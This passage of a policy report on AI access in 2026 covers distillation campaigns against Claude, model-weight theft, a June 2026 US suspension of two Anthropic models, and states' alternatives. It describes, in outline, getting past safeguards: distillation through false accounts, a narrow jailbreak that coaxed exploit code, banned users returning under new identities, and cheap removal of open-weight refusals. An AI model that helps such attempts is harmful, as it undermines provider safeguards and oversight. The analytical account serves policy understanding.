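The periods differ, so the table can't show which campaign grew fastest. Some of the growth may also reflect better detection. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic had put Alibaba's total at 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*.

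*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese technology and said that distillation was common throughout the industry. Anthropic agrees that the method is common but objects to the false accounts and the lack of permission, which Tian's remarks don't address. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper. In September Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude and training on them.

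#### What the answers would cost

The attraction of distillation is largely its price. Suppose that each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges consisted of 2,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. Tokens are the word fragments that models process, and 2,000 of them make about 1,500 English words. Suppose also a list price of $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million of output, roughly what Anthropic charged for its Opus models. Each exchange would then cost 6 cents, and the total would be

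151,000,000 × $0.06 ≈ $9 million.

Companies don't publish what their frontier models cost to train, so this estimate assumes a round figure of $1 billion. The answers would cost about 1 percent of that. The length of the exchanges is the least certain assumption, because an agent working on a large program sends much more text with each request.

| Assumed exchange | Price per exchange | 151 million exchanges | Share of a $1 billion training run |
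|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens in, 2,000 out | $0.06 | $9 million | 0.9% |
| 50,000 tokens in, 2,000 out | $0.30 | $45 million | 4.5% |

If training cost only $200 million, the shares would be about 5 and 23 percent. The actual bill could be lower than either total, because providers give discounts for repeated text and many of the accounts used stolen cards or passwords.

These percentages make distillation look cheaper than it is. The laboratory still needs a capable model to start from, and it has to pay for the computers and staff to train that model on the answers. Anthropic points out that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. Alibaba already had strong models, which most states lack. A state without an AI laboratory could do little with 151 million answers, much as a state without centrifuges could not enrich a tonne of reactor fuel further for use in a weapon.

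#### What distillation transfers

The best public evidence comes from companies that distilled their own models. In 2025 DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, its large reasoning model. One of them, with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8. When DeepSeek instead trained a model of the same size by rewarding correct solutions, that model scored only 47 percent. Distillation can evidently transfer a lot of skill in a field where the examples show each step and the answers are easy to check.

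Distillation worked less well in an earlier experiment. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. The models copied its confident style well enough to impress human raters, but hardly improved on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. The models in that study were much weaker than today's, and the answers contained little step-by-step reasoning. The two experiments suggest that distillation works well for a skill that the examples demonstrate at length, but much less well for knowledge that the student model lacks.

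Anthropic also reports that, in its own research, a distilled model became more useful for dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects. The company argues that general problem-solving ability helps with nearly every task. This is plausible, but Anthropic gives no figures for the effect, and it has an interest in the claim because it favours strict export controls. If the claim is right, filtering out questions about weapons will not stop dangerous abilities from spreading through harmless answers.

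Nobody has shown publicly that distillation can reproduce a whole frontier model, or how much of the progress of Alibaba's Qwen models came from Claude. Making ordinary reactor fuel takes 78 percent of the enrichment work needed for bomb material, a figure that can be calculated exactly, but no comparable figure exists for how much of a model's capability can be copied from its answers. Distillation certainly doesn't copy all of the safeguards, because the classifiers run separately from the model and aren't part of a student model trained on its answers.

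#### How providers resist it

Providers look for large numbers of similar requests from accounts that appear to work together. Anthropic also asks users whose activity looks suspicious to prove their identity. Claude now summarizes its reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes its answers less useful for training other models but also makes it harder for honest customers to check for mistakes.

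According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to extract cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable 5 because the safeguards spoiled the results. It turned to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, whose safeguards Zhipu's employees considered weaker. Stronger safeguards at one company therefore don't achieve much while a competitor sells a similar model with weaker ones. Anthropic had seen no attempts against its Mythos models, which only selected customers could use. Restricting access in this way is probably the most effective defence, but it keeps the model from nearly everyone who might have a good use for it.

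Detection would be harder if the customer were a government, because ordinary use could approach the volume of Alibaba's campaign, which peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. A civil service with 100,000 employees who each sent 20 requests a day would produce 2 million legitimate exchanges. The government could keep the replies and train a model on them years later, when the provider could no longer stop it. An access agreement could forbid this, but the provider would have trouble checking compliance, especially if the customer kept the only records.

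### Theft of the weights

A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model at once and can run it without the provider's classifiers. RAND defines five security levels. The fourth is meant to stop most operations by the leading state hacking agencies, and the fifth is meant to stop even their top-priority operations. Belfield noted that no company had reached the third level as of 2024.

Companies have since strengthened their protection. Anthropic aimed the measures it introduced in May 2025 at criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, and expressly excluded the most sophisticated state attackers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions stricter isolation of the systems used to develop Astra and encryption of its checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a developer saves during training. Encryption protects a stored copy, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model.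 OpenAI does not say how capable an attacker these measures would stop.

The size of a model's weights makes them harder to steal. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. A 1,000-word answer takes up about 6 kilobytes, so the weights are as large as about 170 million answers. A company can limit how much data leaves each computer that holds the weights, so that answers go out normally but copying all the weights would take a long time. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025. They are less useful against an employee who can change the limits or someone who can walk out with a disk.

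Supplying many countries could make the model weights easier to steal. A provider would probably want data centres closer to its users, and each extra site adds buildings, administrators and contractors. Khan got access to Urenco's centrifuge designs while working for a subcontractor, and AI companies also rely on other firms to run their computers.

Frontier models may help thieves steal model weights. OpenAI believes that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them. An AI provider's own computers are systems of this kind. Someone who got round one company's safeguards could use its model to steal another company's weights. Defenders can use the same models to find the flaws first, which is a good reason to give them early access.

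There is little public evidence about how likely any of this is. Even the company may not know that its weights have been stolen, and a state that stole them would have good reason to keep it secret, so the lack of known thefts of recent frontier models is only weak evidence that their weights are safe.

### What a provider can do while it keeps the weights

A provider that keeps the weights can respond when something goes wrong. AISI's testers found that basic methods cheaply remove an open-weight model's refusals, and the developer can't repair weaknesses in copies people have already downloaded.

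A provider can withdraw access to a served model, but a banned user may regain it. The operator of the biology platform returned within days of its ban, using new identities, though it had to keep finding new accounts and a second model for the requests that Claude blocked. The bird flu researcher had to change models when Anthropic retired one of them. Nobody can retire an open-weight model. A served model is also easier to withdraw than fuel, because a supplier can't recall uranium that is already in another state's reactor.

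A provider can also connect events that look harmless separately. Anthropic linked the chikungunya application to a network of resellers and customers, and passed its findings to other laboratories and governments. Someone who did the same work with a downloaded model would have left the developer no record of it. This is probably the strongest argument for holding models centrally, because it applies even when the filters fail.

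The same visibility also means that the customer loses secrecy. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek secretly passed some of its users' requests on to Claude. The requests included working passwords for a Russian government database and plans for a Chinese police system, which Anthropic, an American company, could then read. Those users didn't know where their data was going, but a state that signed an access agreement would, and it would have to decide which of its work to let a foreign company see.

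Providers can improve the safeguards of a model that is already in use, whereas a fuel supplier can't change the composition of fuel rods after delivery. OpenAI reported that joint tests with the American and British institutes led to security improvements in its products. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation several times during 2026 as it learned how the campaigns worked.

AISI expects safeguards to delay the spread of dangerous abilities rather than prevent it, because a model of any given ability becomes cheaper to develop each year. Defenders can use the delay to fix software and prepare for new threats. How much time they get depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. A year's delay would be valuable in cybersecurity, where a fix can reach millions of computers in days, but less so in biology, where a new vaccine has to go through trials and production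 before it protects anyone.

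## The June 2026 suspension of foreign access to two AI models

A provider that keeps the weights can stop serving a model within hours, and its government can force it to. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

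### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released the models on 9 June, a week after President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary process for new frontier models (S&P Global, 2026). Developers could show a model to the government up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access.

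Anthropic and the administration had already clashed over military uses of Claude. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a second dispute, over who could use Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

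Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June. White House officials asked the NSA for help, and the agency replied that users could remove the model's safeguards, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

On 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply, News Times (2026) reports from a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg.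 Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

### The government's grounds and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick cited laws in his letter but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, so the government's case comes from what officials said afterwards. As part of that case, officials told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. If so, anyone with an ordinary account could have used abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

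Officials also blamed Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, said that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not on Jassy's call.

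Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. The company said the technique was narrow and involved asking Fable to read a particular program and repair its flaws, which is everyday work for people who defend computer systems. It said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It also argued that no company could release a new model if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough for a recall.

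On 12 June Anthropic said that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor flaws that were already known. Its fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), acknowledged that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, and all of them could write that code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weakest models.

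The public evidence favours Anthropic on how dangerous this particular technique was. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but it named the models it used, and officials responded with assurances rather than test results. Waiting a few weeks to make sure was still defensible given what the government could know on 12 June. The model was three days old, the NSA had said the model's safeguards could fail, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak.

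But that argument doesn't explain a ban by nationality, because a jailbreak works just as well for a criminal in Ohio as for one in Minsk. The ban probably took this form because Lutnick's department had a law for controlling exports but none for recalling an unsafe model.

### How export law reached an API

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chip equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national.

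The letter cited two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for concern about those services, but it finds no precedent for using that concern to justify restricting people from every other country.

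It was also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Handing over a model's weights would probably count, but someone who uses an API receives only the model's answers, not its weights. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, the department said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

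The department could reply that answers give away part of a model, because a rival can train on them, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this argument by comparison with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover compiled programs, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct an approximation of the source code from them. By the same logic, an answer shouldn't count as a release of the model just because it could be used for distillation. This seems right as a reading of the rules, but it looks weaker as a description of the risk, given the scale of the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in September.

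Lutnick's letter required the same licence for a model's answers as for the model itself. If that reading of the law stands, a state that agrees to use AI without the weights gains no legal protection by doing so, because its supplier may still need a licence to answer its questions.

### Why Americans lost access too

The order applied to organisations incorporated abroad and to anyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality while serving a request. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a Canadian engineer working in Chicago also counted as foreign.

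Business customers made the problem harder because a company may send requests from thousands of employees and customers through one API connection, and some of those requests come from automated agents with no user logged in. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that a foreign employee's indirect use of the model, through an internal tool, could also count as a deemed export. Anthropic would have had to rely on its customers to identify their own foreign users, but the order took effect immediately.

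Customers could still use all of Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, the next best generally available model. The Next Web reported that early Mythos users also kept their access, presumably to the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not name.

Customers got no notice. A business whose software automatically sent requests to Fable 5 had to find each connection and redirect it to another model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to check, before switching, whether the replacement met their rules on data handling and their promises to customers. For a ministry that handles medical or tax records, such checks could easily take longer than the suspension did.

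Customers also had nowhere to appeal. Anthropic could apply for licences, but its users could not apply on its behalf. Kessler told Congress that an "is-informed" letter does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, so no other part of the government had to agree. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that at least 100 executives, security experts and academics wrote to Lutnick in protest. Members of Congress also questioned the new use of export law in a letter of 18 June (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026).

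One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal judge on 23 June to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case when access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The suit therefore ended without a ruling on whether the government may issue such an order again.

### How access returned

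On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. The letter allowed organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again without a licence. Anthropic described the listed groups as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place.

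The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide the next day. Foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5. On 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when those members could have access.

Americans and foreigners got Fable 5 back on the same day, but Americans got Mythos 5 back first. This is probably because Anthropic knew exactly who its Mythos customers were, so the government could restore access for some and not others. It couldn't do that with Fable 5, and American businesses had as much reason as anyone to want the ban lifted. Better identity checks would therefore make it easier for a government to cut off only foreigners, and to keep them cut off.

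Anthropic made several changes before the controls ended. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique Amazon found in more than 99 percent of cases, at the price of more false alarms in routine programming. It also made four commitments:

- to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards
- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
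- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Anthropic presented these as a continuation of earlier cooperation, not as conditions for lifting the ban. Lutnick's wording was closer to a licensing authority's: he said the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, notes that the Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit.

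### The "trusted partners" idea at Evian

The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) met at Evian in France while the ban was in force. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) describes a plan to exempt a limited number of trusted partners, citing three diplomatic sources. Delegates raised it mainly with Lutnick, around the opening dinner. One source said the partners could be countries or companies, so it was still undecided who would be exempt.

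French President Emmanuel Macron took up the idea the next day in talks with other leaders and the heads of the AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). The summit produced nothing firm. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, describes the European effort as an attempt to join a conversation between the White House and one company.

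By early December 2026 no G7 scheme had publicly emerged. American policy kept the phrase "trusted partner" but used it for companies, including the organisations that Lutnick readmitted in June. In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported strong demand among American companies to join a "trusted partner" programme for early access to new models, although the administration had not explained how to qualify. By contrast, states can read the conditions of the IAEA's fuel bank before they apply.

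The European Union was meanwhile trying to get access to Mythos. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had just lost access because of the order. On 1 July, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic and that for the time being it had GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model. An EU delegation was also in the United States to arrange a regular dialogue on technology, which was likely to include frontier models. Regnier added that European legislation was "not up for negotiation".

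Having OpenAI as a second supplier helped the EU, much as a second enrichment company helps a state whose first one fails to deliver. But buying the most capable American models from several companies gives only limited protection, because those companies are all subject to the same government. At the US government's request, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 models on 26 June to a small group of American partners and their staff. The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, had spread its nuclear fuel contracts over suppliers in several countries, so no single government could stop them all.

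The order also undercut the administration's policy of persuading allies to build on American AI. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes a programme that Trump created in July 2025 to sell bundles of chips, models and software to partner countries. When Combs asked about the contradiction, a State Department official replied that promoting American technology and protecting it were "not mutually exclusive". That is true in principle, but a buyer has to know in advance which will take priority. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, asked for trusted partners to help set the controls, so that they would apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

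### Who chooses the recipients of new models

According to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*, OpenAI said that a government access process like the one used for GPT-5.6 should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI accepted the process as the fastest way to a wider release.

Three weeks later CNBC reported that the administration was now deciding which companies and other organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The report relies on two unnamed people, and a White House official denied that the government approves releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the White House called participation voluntary, but it retells CNBC's report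 without independently confirming it.

Both descriptions may be accurate. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process. A company that has seen a competitor lose its two best models in one evening will probably choose to follow it. Since October the government has had an official role in at least one decision, because it reviews every application for Anthropic's highest level of cyber access.

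In September the White House extended its claim to testing by seeking an American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AISI saw them. Its reason was that "they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June. Early testing lets Britain look for dangers and warn its own agencies before a model reaches the public. Under the requested review, that early access would be at American discretion.

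The administration reversed the policy within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American companies could again share unreleased models with AISI. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, confirmed it the next day. Asked how long it would last, he said that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Britain is one of America's closest allies and has the best-funded institute of its kind, so other states can probably expect less favourable treatment.

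Later agreements between the White House and the companies have dealt with matters other than foreign access. On 3 December officials met six companies that had signed an accord on AI safety, and set deadlines between the end of December and 31 January 2027 for external auditors, board reviews and internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists no milestones about supplying foreign governments.

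### Comparison with the fuel decisions of the 1970s

Lawyers compared the June order with earlier controls on chips and cloud software. For a foreign customer, closer parallels are the American halt to new enrichment contracts in 1974 and the export law of 1978, because they also changed the terms for buyers who had come to rely on the United States.

| | Reactor fuel, 1974 and 1978 | AI models, June 2026 |
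|---|---|---|
| Notice | The 1974 halt applied to new contracts; the 1978 law had a grace period | 90 minutes for Anthropic, none for its customers |
| Breadth | All new contracts in 1974; from 1978, mainly states without comprehensive safeguards | All foreign nationals, and in practice all users, but only two models |
| Duration | Years, and for some customers permanent | 18 days of controls; longer for foreign users of Mythos 5 |
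| Remedy | Accept safeguards, get a presidential waiver or find another supplier | Wait for Anthropic and the government to agree, or use another model |

Foreign buyers of American nuclear fuel had much more warning in 1978. India kept receiving fuel for about two years after the law passed, which left time to arrange supply from France. Anthropic's foreign customers learned of the order when the models stopped responding.

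The June order was also broader in a way that should worry states more. India could have kept its fuel by accepting full inspections, but customers in 2026 could do nothing to satisfy the government because the alleged fault lay in Anthropic's safeguards. A state that had honoured every promise in an access agreement would still have lost Fable 5 along with everyone else.

The interruption was much shorter for the AI customers than for the fuel customers. A dispute over a classifier takes less time to settle than one over a country's nuclear policy, and restoring access to the models required no shipments. Both groups had poor remedies, but the fuel customers at least had a published law with conditions they could meet and a president who could waive some of them.

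The analogy with nuclear fuel fails once supply stops. A freshly fuelled reactor can run for a year or more, so an 18-day fuel embargo would probably not have shut any reactors down. Anthropic's customers lost the service less than five hours after Lutnick's letter arrived. But they could switch to a slightly weaker model the same night, while a reactor operator has to find a company that makes fuel assemblies that fit the reactor.

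The suspension did limited damage partly because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and hardly any ministry can have moved essential work to it by then. The same order would be much harder to cope with if it cut off a model that a health service had used for several years and adapted to its own records and language. No state has yet faced that situation.

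## What states can use instead of a foreign supplier's model

A government that loses access to a foreign model needs a substitute, and the quality of that substitute also affects which terms the government will accept beforehand. Suppose access to a frontier model is worth $100 million a year to a government and the best substitute is worth $90 million. The government should refuse any conditions that cost it more than $10 million a year, counting the risk of a cut-off. If the substitute is worth only $20 million, the supplier can ask for conditions that cost the government up to $80 million a year.

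The value of the recipient's pledge also depends on how the supplier's model compares with the alternatives. The United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium when it had no enrichment programme to give up, and a state with no way to get its own model would also lose little by promising to do without one. A state that can download a nearly equal model for free has no reason to make that promise.

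*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that the larger economies outside the United States and China bargain for access. If the United States denies them frontier AI and China offers it, the post argues, they should be willing to switch sides and stop sending AI chips to America. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a workshop held in June 2026, agrees that leverage can deter a cut-off but warns that a state may be able to use it only once, because suppliers will then look for other partners.

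### Open-weight models

The cheapest substitute is an open-weight model. The strongest ones in 2026 have mostly come from Chinese companies, including Zhipu, or Z.ai (GLM), Moonshot (Kimi) and DeepSeek.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It compared models on an index that combines the results of many tests. For each day, it measured the time since the leading closed model was last not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag would be six months if the open model had to score strictly higher to count as having caught up.

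Four months is probably too low an estimate of the gap. On the same index, the open models were 8 points behind, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, which developers can't prepare for, and Epoch can't score models that companies haven't released. *How far behind are open models*, an article on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the gap is almost twice what public tests show.

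AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In these simulations, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared GLM-5.2's overall ability with that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer results, for hacking and for visual reasoning.

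| Test | Lag of the best open-weight models | Model or period |
|---|---|---|
| Index of many tests | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule | January to May 2026 |
| Short hacking tasks | 4 months | GLM-5.2, June 2026 |
| Simulated attacks on networks | Almost 7 months | GLM-5.2, June 2026 |
| US government tests of overall ability | About 6 months | GLM-5.2, June 2026 |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | September 2026 |
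| Index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 months | GLM-5.3, October 2026 |

The tests differ too much to show whether the lag is growing. AISI's figure had fallen from a range of six to ten months during most of 2025, while Epoch's general figure had risen slightly from three months.

A lag in months also doesn't measure how much better the newer models are. AISI found some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and said it could not predict from its figures when open models would match those two. A later joint test by the British and American institutes supports that caution. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking but could not complete the hardest stages of exploiting flaws in Chrome, where the leading American models were far ahead.

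Open-weight models are cheap to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model was weaker. A state that wants independence would buy its own machines. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would cost $275 to $300 billion including data centres, or up to $100,000 per chip. Eight chips have enough memory for a model with a trillion weights, so a ministry could start with less than $1 million of equipment. A whole civil service would need many such sets.

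Once the weights are on the state's own machines, nobody can withdraw them. This is the closest AI equivalent to fuel already in the reactor, and a state can arrange it without asking any agency. The state still depends on foreign companies for the next model and for replacement chips, and it has to supply the safeguards itself. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop hacking tools and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with.

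### National models below the frontier

Some governments are paying for their own models, knowing that these won't match the best American ones. South Korea supports several competing groups of companies. Its government counted eight notable South Korean models in 2025, compared with 35 from China and 59 from the United States, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Japan's Noetra project, with 44 investors, is developing models for robots and factories.

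These projects are small by frontier standards. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, less than 1 percent of the number in Leicht's estimate. At his price for the older Blackwell chips, that many would cost about $2.6 billion, and Rubin chips probably cost more. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI data centres, to be funded with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from investors. Five American companies were expected to spend more than $700 billion that year.

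National models also leave much of a state's dependence on foreign suppliers in place. Noetra's chips are American, so the US government could restrict further deliveries. The French company Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, relies increasingly on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for money and customers. Brookings adds that nearly free Chinese models weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model.

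Leicht doubts that a "fast follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier, would give much protection against American restrictions. If the United States withholds its best models, a follower can't study or distil them, and its own model would be inferior to the one that gives America its advantage. If the best models remain on sale, buying them is cheaper than developing an inferior alternative.

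This argument does not account for short interruptions. In June 2026 the best model on the market was unavailable for less than three weeks, and a slightly weaker one would have kept most offices working. But a downloaded model provides that backup for far less money than a national one, so a national model has to justify its cost in some other way, such as better performance in a language with few speakers or use in places where a Chinese model is unacceptable. Brookings expects that regulators and insurers may refuse Chinese control systems in hospitals and power grids, however cheap they are.

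Stanford FSI says states must work out which tasks need frontier models and which can use "good enough" AI, and finds that many national plans haven't done so. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, recommend that these countries compete at adapting frontier models to their governments and economies. This would probably bring more benefit per dollar, but it would also make losing access to those models more damaging unless the state keeps a substitute ready.

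### A frontier model built by several states

Only another frontier model could fully replace a frontier model. Urenco's founders pooled their money because none of them could develop competitive centrifuges alone, and *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) makes a similar case for AI. According to the paper, the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, a lead that no mid-sized economy can overcome by itself.

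Leicht estimates that an allied project would cost about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to keep public support, such as electricity subsidies | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Rented and requisitioned computers until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
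| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI programming agents | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

The staff budget includes guaranteed packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for about seven founders, to compensate them for giving up shares in American companies. Leicht warns that his computing figures could be far off and claims only that they are of the right order of magnitude. Even at half the price, the project would cost more than 500 times as much as a small national enrichment plant. If it went well, it might produce a frontier model within about two years of launch.

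Leicht thinks the countries could afford this but probably won't do it. He told 80,000 Hours that no treasury would happily pay its share of a speculative project with no clear customers. He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely to join, since Britain, Japan and South Korea depend too much on American protection. The United States could tempt members away one at a time with data centres or exemptions from export controls, and voters who fear AI might object to paying for more of it. His interviewer, Reed, said that every six months of delay adds about $100 billion to the project's cost.

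The hardest problem is that the project would need American chips and, at first, American programming agents. A government that withheld a model for security reasons would have the same reasons to stop allies from building an equal one. Leicht proposes a counter-threat that the allies would withhold the European machines chipmakers need if chip deliveries stopped. Brookings advises against using such dependence as a weapon because it would provoke the confrontation the allies want to avoid. It also describes a draft State Department letter to partner governments, which says that membership of an American supply-chain pact is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters, which reported the draft, could not establish whether the department would send it.

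guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, praises the essay but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing. A cheaper plan would answer that worry, but the one from Brookings, which concentrates on industrial AI, would also take several hundred billion dollars. Brookings admits that the most plausible sources of public money could supply only tens of billions. For the next few years, then, a jointly built frontier model gives states little to bargain with, because the United States has no reason to believe that they will build it.

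### The dispute over restricting open weights

Since downloaded models are the best substitute most states have, they have a strong interest in whether developers keep publishing weights. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, builds the argument from four premises:

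1. Most countries can't train advanced models. Only 30 countries have public cloud centres with AI chips, so open weights are one of the few ways for poorer states to have a model they control.
2. If governments restrict these models and offer nothing in their place, users will turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and providers that nobody supervises.
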